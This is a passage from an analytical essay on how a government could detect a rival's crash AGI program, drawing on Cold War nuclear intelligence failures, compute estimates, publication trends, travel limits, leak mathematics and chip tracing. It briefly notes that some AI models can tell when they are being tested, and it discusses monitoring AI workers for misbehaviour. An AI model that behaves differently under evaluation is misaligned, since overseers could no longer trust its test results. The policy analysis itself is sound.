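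The outsiders were partly right by accident. Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves had in mind, especially scarce uranium and ruined industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. Groves failed to allow for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first and to strip factories from occupied lands. Groves had in effect estimated how long a normal Soviet effort would take, although his September 1945 forecast also included a faster schedule for a "major effort", which is what a crash program is.

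Gordin also noticed that people kept saying "five years" no matter what year it was. Some meant the time to a first test, while others may have meant the time to a working reactor or a stockpile of bombs. Their agreement made the number look reliable, although they had reached it by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning.

### How typical was the mistake?

American intelligence has a much better record on nuclear weapons than the failure of 1949 suggests, according to the political scientist Alex Bollfrass. He used government archives to compare how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. In his summary for Good Authority, he reports that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European services were wrong half the time. He adds that since the 1960s,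 underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates.

In *Misunderestimation* (2006), the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found that the United States had overestimated these programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. In *Weapons grade*, Koch describes Montgomery's later work and gives the number of overestimates as nine out of 16. Montgomery thinks existing policy was often to blame. For example, American warnings about North Korea's uranium program grew more ominous as relations between the two countries worsened.

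The studies probably differ because they count different things. Bollfrass counts estimates, so a country that analysts judged many times can weigh heavily in his total. Montgomery and Mount count countries, and only those that may have wanted a bomb. This choice can greatly change the result. If a service looks at 100 countries, five of which have secret programs, and reports that none of them does, it is right 95 percent of the time but misses all five programs. A service can therefore score well overall and still have a poor record on actual weapons programs, although a high score does show that it is not constantly raising false alarms.

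Accuracy also changes over time. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct, but they were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s. He concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures.

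Bollfrass's study suggests that the Soviet program of the 1940s was an especially difficult case. Intelligence services did worse on large and complex programs, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for it. They also did worse on programs that imported a lot, which is surprising because foreign purchases should be easier to trace than domestic ones. In the Bitterfeld case, Western intelligence followed the calcium almost box by box but still got the date wrong because it did not know what the Soviets already had at home.

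The same problem continued after Stalin's death. By 1965, Bukharin writes, American intelligence had found every Soviet center for producing fissile material, mainly from the air and from space. But it could not see inside the buildings. In a 1964 estimate, it judged that the Soviets were unlikely to be producing much uranium-235 with centrifuges, although a full industrial centrifuge plant was already running. In 1967 Lowenhaupt still listed the centrifuge among the methods that German scientists had studied at Sukhumi but the Soviets had never used.

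None of these counts shows how far to trust a forecast of when a rival will succeed, because a researcher could score the same estimate as a success, a near miss or a serious failure, depending on the question. American analysts were right throughout the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb. They were off by ten months on the earliest date they thought possible, and by almost four years on the date they thought most likely.

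## What would count as a decision to launch a crash AGI program

In the 1940s only a government had any use for 60 tons of uranium metal a month, so an order on that scale was strong evidence of a state decision. There is no equally clear sign for AGI, because private companies already pursue it openly and with vast sums. In late September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, and Anthropic had told prospective investors how it might come to be worth more than $2 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A rival with companies like these would have huge data centers and secretive laboratories whether or not its government had a program.

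Roosevelt had to start an industry in 1942, but a government that wanted AGI fast could redirect an existing one. It would have decided to launch a crash program if it made AGI itself the goal and gave one effort priority over paying customers in access to researchers, money and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). Buying AI for its army, regulating AI or calling it vital would not be enough.

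### Forms a program could take

| Form | What the government would do | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | Make companies give much of their compute to one project | Customers lose access or pay more; companies delay their own models |
| State takeover | Take control of one or more leading companies | New laws or share purchases; new managers; foreign staff leaving |
| Secret program | Run a separate project while the companies carry on | Very little at first, apart from people and equipment dropping out of view |
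| Subsidy without control | Help pay for the companies' work but leave them in charge | Budgets, loans, tax breaks and fast permits, most of them public |

Pooling compute would be the hardest to hide, because so many businesses now depend on the same chips. The US government could try it under the Defense Production Act, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept defense contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. If a government project took enough of the compute, companies could no longer train leading models, even though they remained privately owned. Whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts is disputed, so an attempt would probably lead to a public lawsuit.

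A takeover could come in small steps that are each easy to explain in another way. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials test their new models before release (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Washington Examiner, 2026). In June, senior officials had reportedly discussed buying stakes in major AI companies (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Transformer). A government might buy shares to gain control, or just to get some of the profits.

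A government may also never need to take over its AI companies fully. Modern armies need electricity, steel and jet engines, yet the American government has mostly bought these from private firms and kept only particular military designs secret. An observer who expects a crash program to begin with nationalization could therefore miss one.

Some AI work is already secret. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. But using a company's model in secret is very different from training a new one, and a military would want to use existing models this way with or without a crash program.

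Government subsidies for AI companies would not amount to a crash program as long as the companies chose their own goals and competed for the same chips and staff. But subsidies might bring AGI almost as quickly, so an observer could correctly report that a rival had no crash program and still badly misjudge its pace.

### How big a national project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, estimates how much compute an American national project could gather. The estimate assumes that political support is ample and that the government starts the project, pools the companies' compute and spends the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. That share was 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year today, and 0.8 percent for Apollo,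 or about $244 billion.

Their first calculation starts from the money. Suppose the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware. Each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, so three years of spending buys about four times as much as the first year alone. At 2025 prices a dollar bought 22 billion operations per second. The project then trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips run at 40 percent of capacity, but less precise arithmetic doubles their speed, for a combined factor of 0.8:

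*0.8 × 4 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.8 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations*

Their second calculation starts from the chips that American companies were already on course to buy. Pooled, these would equal about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That was around 500 times the largest training run when they wrote, for xAI's Grok 3, and 10,000 times the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.

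The two calculations give similar answers because the companies were already heading for spending on the scale of Apollo. Total American spending on AI could reach the level of a national project without any decision in Washington, so a rival could learn little about such a decision from the total. A project would change who controls the compute. Berg and Ho reckon that pooling alone would give the largest effort four to five times as much compute as before and bring its progress forward by about a year. The full project would be about two years ahead of the trend.

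By late 2026, parts of the estimate were out of date. If the largest training runs have kept growing about fourfold a year, a trend Epoch examined earlier, they are now roughly 12 times the size of Grok 3's, and the national project's run would be about 40 times their size instead of 500 times. Berg and Ho also assumed three years of spending, but a government that decided in December 2026 would have only one year left before the end of 2027. It could not buy enough new hardware in that time, but it could take over what companies had already bought. A late decision would therefore be more likely to involve pooling, which customers would notice.

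Berg and Ho point out that however many chips a project has, its engineers need time to run experiments and trial runs before a much larger training run. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of hardware.

By their figures, a secret program that diverted 5 percent of the pooled compute could perform 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, 25 times as many as training Grok 3 took, and customers might never notice the loss. But the largest company would still have four or five times as much compute. A secret program of that size would make sense mainly if it could start from the companies' own models or had much better methods.

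### American announcements

Governments sometimes run crash programs openly. Apollo was public from the start, and officials might announce an AGI program to win money from Congress or to impress a rival. Official statements can therefore be signs of a decision to launch one, but comparisons with the Manhattan Project are now so common that they are weak evidence. Malmgren (2026) published *AI is Trump’s Manhattan Project* in September, and Tooze (2026) published *AI is not the new “Manhattan Project”* a month later.

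The Manhattan Project comparison became prominent in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its first recommendation. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A Chinese analyst could reasonably have seen these statements as evidence of a race, because the commission had named AGI as the goal and an official with a large budget and many supercomputers had then made the same comparison.

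But the commission can only advise. Its members would have had little reason to call for a program they knew already existed, so their report was, if anything, slight evidence against a program in 2024. Maslov's 1941 proposal for a uranium weapon was just as explicit, and the Soviet government turned it down.

The Genesis Mission looked much more like a decision, because it came from the president. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order that described America as being in a race for dominance in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He put the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, in charge. The department was to build a secure platform that could train large models, and had 90 days to list the computing resources it could draw on, including those of its industry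 partners. A government that later wanted to pool compute for AGI would find such a list useful.

The rest of the order is evidence against a crash AGI program. It does not mention AGI. It required the Department of Energy to choose at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and try to show within 270 days that the platform could help with one of them. The department's announcement said the aim was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which is a long deadline for a crash program. Trump set no budget, as Scientific American noted, and made the work depend on funding from Congress.

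The funding that followed was small and spread thinly. In July 2026 federal agencies committed just over $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), about 4 percent of what Berg and Ho's smaller project would spend in a year. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies only 19. In November 2026 the mission's director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He also denied that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

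The money should outweigh the language, as an invented example shows. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that America has a crash program. He thinks Trump would have an 80 percent chance of issuing an order like this if there were a program and a 60 percent chance if there weren't, so the order raises his estimate only to 25 percent. A year later he sees a modest budget and a director pleading for funds. He would expect to see that 90 percent of the time without a program and 30 percent with one, since the real program might be somewhere else. His estimate falls to 10 percent.

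Some Chinese readers considered the Genesis Mission's aim as well as its slogan. An article on the site Huxiu (2026), *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The United States officially launches the Genesis Mission"), compared the mission with the Manhattan Project but said the aim was not to train a bigger chatbot.

The White House accord is harder to interpret, partly because of its name. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. A foreign analyst who counted references to superintelligence in American documents would have seen them rise sharply that autumn, although nobody had started building anything new.

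Trump's remarks support the view that the accord was part of a race. Three days before the signing, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was leading China "by a lot", according to an Al Jazeera report republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The government was also keeping secret its rules for getting early access to new models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish them. A suspicious rival could infer from these facts that an intelligence chief was taking charge of the country's best AI.

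The companies agreed to much less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies did not pool compute or accept a common goal. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, commissioned a report on the risks and discussed no new laws at its first meeting. Trump said the task force would consult consumers and religious organizations (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The accord is consistent with a race between companies that the government is content to leave in charge. It is modest evidence against a government takeover at that date, though officials could change course quickly.

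### Chinese plans and statements

China's published plans are just as ambiguous. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Two months later, in their proposals for the next five-year plan, Communist Party leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies.

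Neither document is good evidence of a crash program, though an American who expected a race could see the two as one strategy, in which the state first secures the chips and then mobilizes the whole economy behind AI. China would want its own chips even if it had no interest in AGI, because American export controls threaten its supply. The AI Plus targets concern how widely people use AI, not how capable it becomes. The documents are not good evidence against a crash program either, since Stalin's order of August 1945 was secret and a Chinese order might be too.

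Diplomatic statements are even weaker evidence. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to this, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). It would probably have given the same answer with or without a secret program. The two governments also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to meet for the first time by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). That makes an all-out race only somewhat less likely, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles while building more of them.

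Outsiders can check whether China is meeting its public targets for AI adoption. Factories, offices and phone users who rely on AI agents need compute every day. If Beijing moved a large share of the country's scarce chips to one training project, Chinese companies would have to ration their AI services, and the government would start to miss those targets.

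## Papers, staff and inside sources as signs of an AGI program

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for business reasons, so missing papers are much weaker evidence of a crash program than they were in 1942, when Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. A rival can also watch what happens to AI researchers and look for people inside a project who are willing to talk. Inside sources may matter even more than they did in the 1940s, because AI research leaves fewer physical traces than bomb work. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that data centers and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips.

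A sign's value depends mostly on how often it would appear without a program. The chances in this table are rough guesses for late 2026 and are meant only to show how much the signs differ.

| Sign | Chance with a program | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies publish little about their best models | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| China limits foreign travel by AI researchers | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
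| An insider says there is a secret program but offers no proof | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| The leading Chinese companies all stop releasing open models within a few months | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Dozens of leading researchers drop out of view at about the same time | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| An insider supplies evidence that experts can check | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

An observer who starts by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a program exists would raise it to about 6 percent after the first sign in the table, and to 51 percent after the last.

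### How AI companies went quiet

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. Companies' share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then dropped markedly, although it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. Company papers were better documented than academic ones. One explanation in the study is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, so they can release the code and data without losing an advantage. If that is right, a rival who only counts papers will miss the important change in what the papers are about.

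A secret state program can hardly explain this decline, which began years before a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers papers up to 2022, suggests that the decline happened because companies were cutting costs after the pandemic and turning to preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for conference review. A company could therefore stop appearing at conferences while publishing as much as before.

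Companies are also disclosing less about the models they sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of large AI models on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The scores exaggerate the change somewhat, because the index used new criteria in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

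Companies were most secretive about their training data and training compute. A rival would especially want to know the compute, because a training run much larger than a company could afford would suggest that a government was helping. But companies were already hiding that figure, so a government could start helping without outsiders noticing any new secrecy.

Stanford HAI concludes that how open a company is depends mainly on its own priorities, not on industry-wide pressures. If one company stops describing its models, it has therefore probably just changed its policy. Several competitors doing so in the same month would be more surprising.

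Official censorship would be easier to notice than missing papers. American law classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default, and Scher cites this as a precedent for making AI researchers submit their results for review before they publish. Researchers at many companies and universities would know about such a rule, and some would surely complain in public. Even then, the rule would not prove that a crash program had been approved, because Gregory Breit's committee began holding back fission papers two years before Roosevelt approved any factories.

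### If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models

Several leading Chinese companies release their models as open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download a model and use it for any purpose. Since DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, observers have speculated that this practice might end (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), but the releases have continued.

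A sudden stop would be informative, as the gap in the physics journals was, because it would break an established habit. In the meantime, foreigners can test every open model to see how good Chinese AI is, which nobody could do with a Soviet reactor. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that a developer's known resources don't explain. Such a gain might mean that the developer had secret help, and would be a reason to investigate further. But he warns that researchers still can't predict well how compute and data turn into abilities, and that some models can tell when someone is testing them.

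Beijing has other reasons to restrict open models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. The officials wanted to protect national security, and powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made them more anxious to safeguard Chinese technology. In a speech later that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

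In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Days later, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Under the draft rules, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but the government would control transfers of the technology itself.

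These rules have made a stop in open releases less informative than it would have been in early 2025. An observer then might have put the chance of a stop without a crash program at 5 percent. Now that officials can end open releases by refusing to register them, 20 percent is more reasonable. If the chance of a stop with a program is 50 percent, the likelihood ratio has fallen from 10 to 2.5. An observer who initially gave a program a 5 percent chance would now raise that to 12 percent after a stop, instead of 34 percent.

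How the releases stopped would help explain why. If a company stopped for business reasons, its competitors would probably keep releasing models and try to win its users. If Beijing stopped the releases to keep technology at home, Chinese customers would still get new models and foreigners could still use them online. But if a state project had taken the companies' chips and best engineers, new models would be late for everyone, including customers in China.

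Continued releases are slight evidence against a program. On the same figures, a year in which they don't stop should lower a 5 percent estimate to about 3 percent, but no further, because a government could let companies give away last year's models while it kept the newest for itself.

### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

In 2026, China began requiring leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Beijing had long imposed such controls on sensitive researchers and on executives of state-owned companies, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Rules on foreign investment that took effect on 1 July also limit how companies may send technical staff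 abroad.

By late September the limits also applied to some families. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) ("They fear technology leaks"), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for a short trip, and that officials plan to add more people to the list. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) ("Afraid they will all run off to America?"), a Taiwanese summary, adds that the ban is not a blanket one and that it is unclear whether the same rules apply to every restricted person's family.

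A government with a crash program would almost certainly do something like this, but China had other good reasons to do it. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, had made officials more worried about losing technology and talent, and they eventually forced Meta to undo the deal. China's new exit rules, in force since 15 September, also apply far beyond AI. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the authorities can stop anyone who breaks the rules on technology exports from leaving the country. A political scientist in Singapore told AFP, the newspaper's source, that outsiders would learn how China uses these powers only from actual cases.

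The people under restriction were still founders, executives and researchers at private companies. It would be a much stronger sign of an AGI program if they began gathering at one state laboratory, as German uranium specialists did at the Elektrostal factory.

The travel limits also make China harder to watch. Foreign intelligence officers can approach a researcher much more easily at a conference in Europe than at an office in Hangzhou, so fewer trips probably mean fewer sources. Hearing nothing about a Chinese program should therefore reassure an American analyst less than it would have in 2025. The limits should also reduce the number of Chinese researchers at foreign conferences, so an analyst who already counts the limits as a sign of a program should not count the absences as a second one.

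### Researchers who drop out of view

During the war Rudolf Peierls used university lecture lists to check whether German physicists were at their usual posts. A rival could similarly compare the contributor lists that companies publish with successive models and see which names were missing from the later ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) counts 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

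Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to developing the most advanced AI. That is too many to follow closely, but an intelligence service could track the few hundred who matter most. It would look for those who had left their companies without turning up at a competitor, a university or a start-up.

Most people who disappear from the lists will have an innocent reason. AI researchers change jobs often, and start-ups sometimes hide their work from competitors. A company may also stop naming its staff to keep rivals from hiring them away. One missing name is very weak evidence of an AGI program. If dozens of leading researchers from competing companies disappeared within a few months, a new start-up would be a poor explanation, particularly if no investor seemed to be funding one.

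An American project might create a more distinctive pattern. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reported in May 2025 that, by some counts, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. A secret project might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. Analysts in Beijing might then see Chinese-born researchers lose access to the most advanced work while their American colleagues disappeared from public view. But American companies might also restrict foreign staff simply because they feared theft.

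An AGI project might not need any of its staff to disappear from public view. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would work at a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, said that most work at an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only small groups would have to work under the strictest isolation, and the rest of the staff could keep their old offices and public profiles.

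### Spies and intruders

Spies could learn about decisions that never appear in papers or on staff lists. The most capable espionage organizations have more than 1,000 people, including hackers, case officers and engineers. AI Frontiers describes how such an organization could attack an AI project over many years. It might recruit employees at every level, tamper with hardware before delivery, and study a data center's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to the models inside.

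Scher thinks private companies' security is unlikely to withstand intrusion by a well-resourced state. If a government built its program inside existing companies, an intruder who could read executives' messages might learn of the decision within days, whereas Moscow waited weeks for the papers that John Cairncross took in 1941. Moving the work to computers with no outside connection would make intrusion much harder, but the companies would have to build secure rooms, vet staff and change their suppliers, and outsiders might notice these changes.

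A rival that stole a model's weights could find out exactly how capable the model was, but could not tell from them whether the government had ordered the work or who was paying for it. A message from a minister ordering companies to hand over their chips would be much better evidence of a decision, even though it would contain no technical secrets.

China and the United States have accused each other of stealing the capabilities of AI models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models. Distillation can copy some abilities of a model that is on sale, but it reveals nothing about a secret model that outsiders cannot query.

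### How many people have to know

Large projects leak because so many people have to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues note that the published lists of contributors leave out many others who might know of a project, such as data center builders and suppliers' staff. If each person who knows has the same small chance *p* of telling a foreign government or the press in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

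*chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 0.5 percent, a project with Gemini's 1,254 contributors would almost certainly leak within a year. The chance would be 76 percent with GPT-4's 287 contributors and 14 percent with 30 people. A small team can also choose its members more carefully. If that cut each person's chance of leaking to 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak from 30 people would be about 3 percent.

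A leak may reach one rival and not another. The Manhattan Project leaked badly to Moscow, but German intelligence learned almost nothing about it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that Stalin knew more about the American bomb than Congress did. He expects that the Chinese leadership would likewise find out about a secret American AGI project even if the American public did not.

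Companies and governments could make leaks much rarer if AI did most of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, describes how this might work during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. One of its examples is a hypothetical secret military project in North Korea whose staff cannot leave the site, take frequent lie-detector tests and have all their conversations monitored. Such measures are expensive and make people work less well. They would cost little with AI workers, because an AI cannot walk out of the building and its developers can record everything it writes and erase its memory.

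A few senior scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its junior researchers to unrelated teams to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. If it dismissed them instead, it could say it wanted a smaller and more talented staff. AI systems could also monitor the remaining employees' computers for signs that someone was about to leak information.

There are good objections to this, several of which the essay raises. A company may be unable to improve a model further until millions of customers have used it, in which case the company could not keep the model secret. It would also need enormous amounts of electricity and constant new investment. A government could provide the money, but then more officials would know about the project. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

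Baker and colleagues agree that automation would weaken methods that depend on people talking, but they expect some people to remain, such as the project's leaders, the workers who maintain its data centers and those who oversee its AI systems. A technician might know that a building had suddenly become much busier, but only the leaders would know why.

Automation would also move secrets from people's heads into computers. Human teams settle many things in conversation, but thousands of AI workers would exchange written instructions and results, and a careful project would record them all to check for misbehavior. An intruder who reached those records could learn more than Klaus Fuchs knew. A rival facing a small, automated project would therefore do better to hack its network than to recruit its researchers, unless the project's computers were completely cut off from the outside.

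### Months of hidden progress

Even without a state program, the public sees AI progress late. Kokotajlo guessed, without giving data, that companies usually announced an important new capability about three to nine months after first having it. He published the essay containing this guess after his group's *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, but had drafted it about a year earlier, so the guess describes the companies of 2024 or 2025. He also predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would keep its results secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

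The essay on secret intelligence explosions, from about the same time, says that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones. Both descriptions can be true, because the importance of a delay depends on how fast the technology is moving:

*hidden progress = length of the delay × speed of progress*

If AI workers made research four times as fast, a six-month delay in publishing models would hide progress that used to take two years. A rival who judged the project by its published models could then be badly wrong about its pace when pace mattered most.

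A government that wants to know whether a rival has AGI should therefore allow for the delay. If a company announces a major advance in December, its researchers may have been using it since the spring or summer. Such a delay doesn't show that the company has a secret state project, because companies normally test a model and prepare it for customers before releasing it.

### What verification studies propose

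Researchers have begun to work out how states could check that nobody is running a secret AI project. Most assume that the states have already signed an agreement. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI development, with each of the two free to run its own checks on the other. In a later study, Scher lists 28 methods that could help verify limits on AI research. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects.

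Whistleblowers would need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. Scher would model the reward on an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. China's new travel limits would make that offer much less useful, since researchers cannot easily bring a spouse and children who need permission to go abroad.

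Inspectors could also interview researchers about their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. A group of people may find it hard to tell the same lie convincingly, and inspectors could use any contradictions to decide where to look next. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better ones, because governments could abuse them.

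Several of Scher's proposals concern researchers' jobs. Intelligence agencies could use financial records to spot unusual hiring or chip rentals. At companies that had declared themselves to inspectors, software could monitor researchers' work computers, and door records could show whether someone was secretly working elsewhere. These checks would be intrusive, and they would miss any researcher a government had hidden from the inspectors.

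States could introduce some of these methods quickly. Scher considers whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work straightforward to set up, but he thinks monitoring what chips are doing still needs a lot of research. He is also uncertain how well countries could verify limits on research overall. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three people-based methods "unclear", because it depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

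A government that suspects a rival today has no such agreement, so it cannot interview the rival's researchers or send in inspectors. It can still spy, and it can offer money and asylum to anyone who gets in touch. National intelligence agencies may be the best source even where an agreement exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than from its own inspectors.

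A government could also propose inspections and see whether its rival refuses. A state with a secret program would have more reason to refuse, but a state without one might also refuse to protect its companies' secrets. A refusal would be much stronger evidence if the state had already signed an agreement to admit inspectors.

### Would leaders believe a true report?

Lavrenty Beria distrusted the London papers because they seemed too good. An AGI insider might have the opposite problem of sounding like the people who have exaggerated AI progress for years. The essay on secret intelligence explosions imagines a researcher who writes online that the explosion has started. Readers could easily dismiss as hype any claims that the company's AI could speed up research enormously. Some employees would probably make such claims whether or not there was a secret program, so the table gives an unsupported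 claim a ratio of only 2.

One reader of the essay replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of a model doing research by itself or a large volume of internal correspondence. Another suggested that a company could protect itself by constantly arranging fake leaks, so that people would stop listening. Honest exaggeration and ordinary rumors would have much the same effect even if no company did this.

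Documents are also weaker evidence than they were in 1941, because AI can now write convincing emails and technical records with very little effort. Experts should therefore give more weight to evidence that a forger could not produce. If an insider's model had solved a difficult problem that no public model could solve, outsiders could check the answer without trusting the insider, though they would still have to confirm that no person or public model had found it first. Such an answer would be strong evidence of a hidden capability, but a private company might have developed that capability without government involvement.

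An insider's report of a state decision would be harder to check. In a project that kept its teams apart, an engineer might not know where the money came from, and managers might have given him a false explanation. He could mistake a commercial project with unusually strict security for a crash program and report it in good faith. A report from an official who had seen the order would be stronger evidence, but few people would have seen it, and the government would watch them closely.

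An official denial of a whistleblower's report should barely change a foreign government's estimate of whether the report is true. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an American AGI project to bring in the president early, so that he would treat anyone who exposed it as a traitor. The White House could then help to discredit the whistleblower, but it would also deny a false report. Investigating the whistleblower for leaking secrets would be more revealing than calling him a liar, because a government would have less reason to investigate him if he had made the story up.

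## Chips, electricity and buildings as signs of an AGI program

A government can order its researchers to keep quiet, but training a leading AI model also takes many thousands of specialized chips, buildings to hold them and a lot of electricity. Foreign observers have a good chance of finding a large data center that nobody is trying to hide. It is much harder to learn what the data center is for, because commercial AI, military AI and a crash AGI program all use the same chips. An order for chips therefore could not reveal as much as the Soviet order for calcium did in 1947.

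### Following the chips

Only a few companies can make the best AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, notes that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Anyone who can follow these companies' sales can estimate how many chips exist and who bought them.

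Epoch AI already uses financial reports and company disclosures to trace AI chips to their owners. According to Epoch figures reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world had 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though still a high one.

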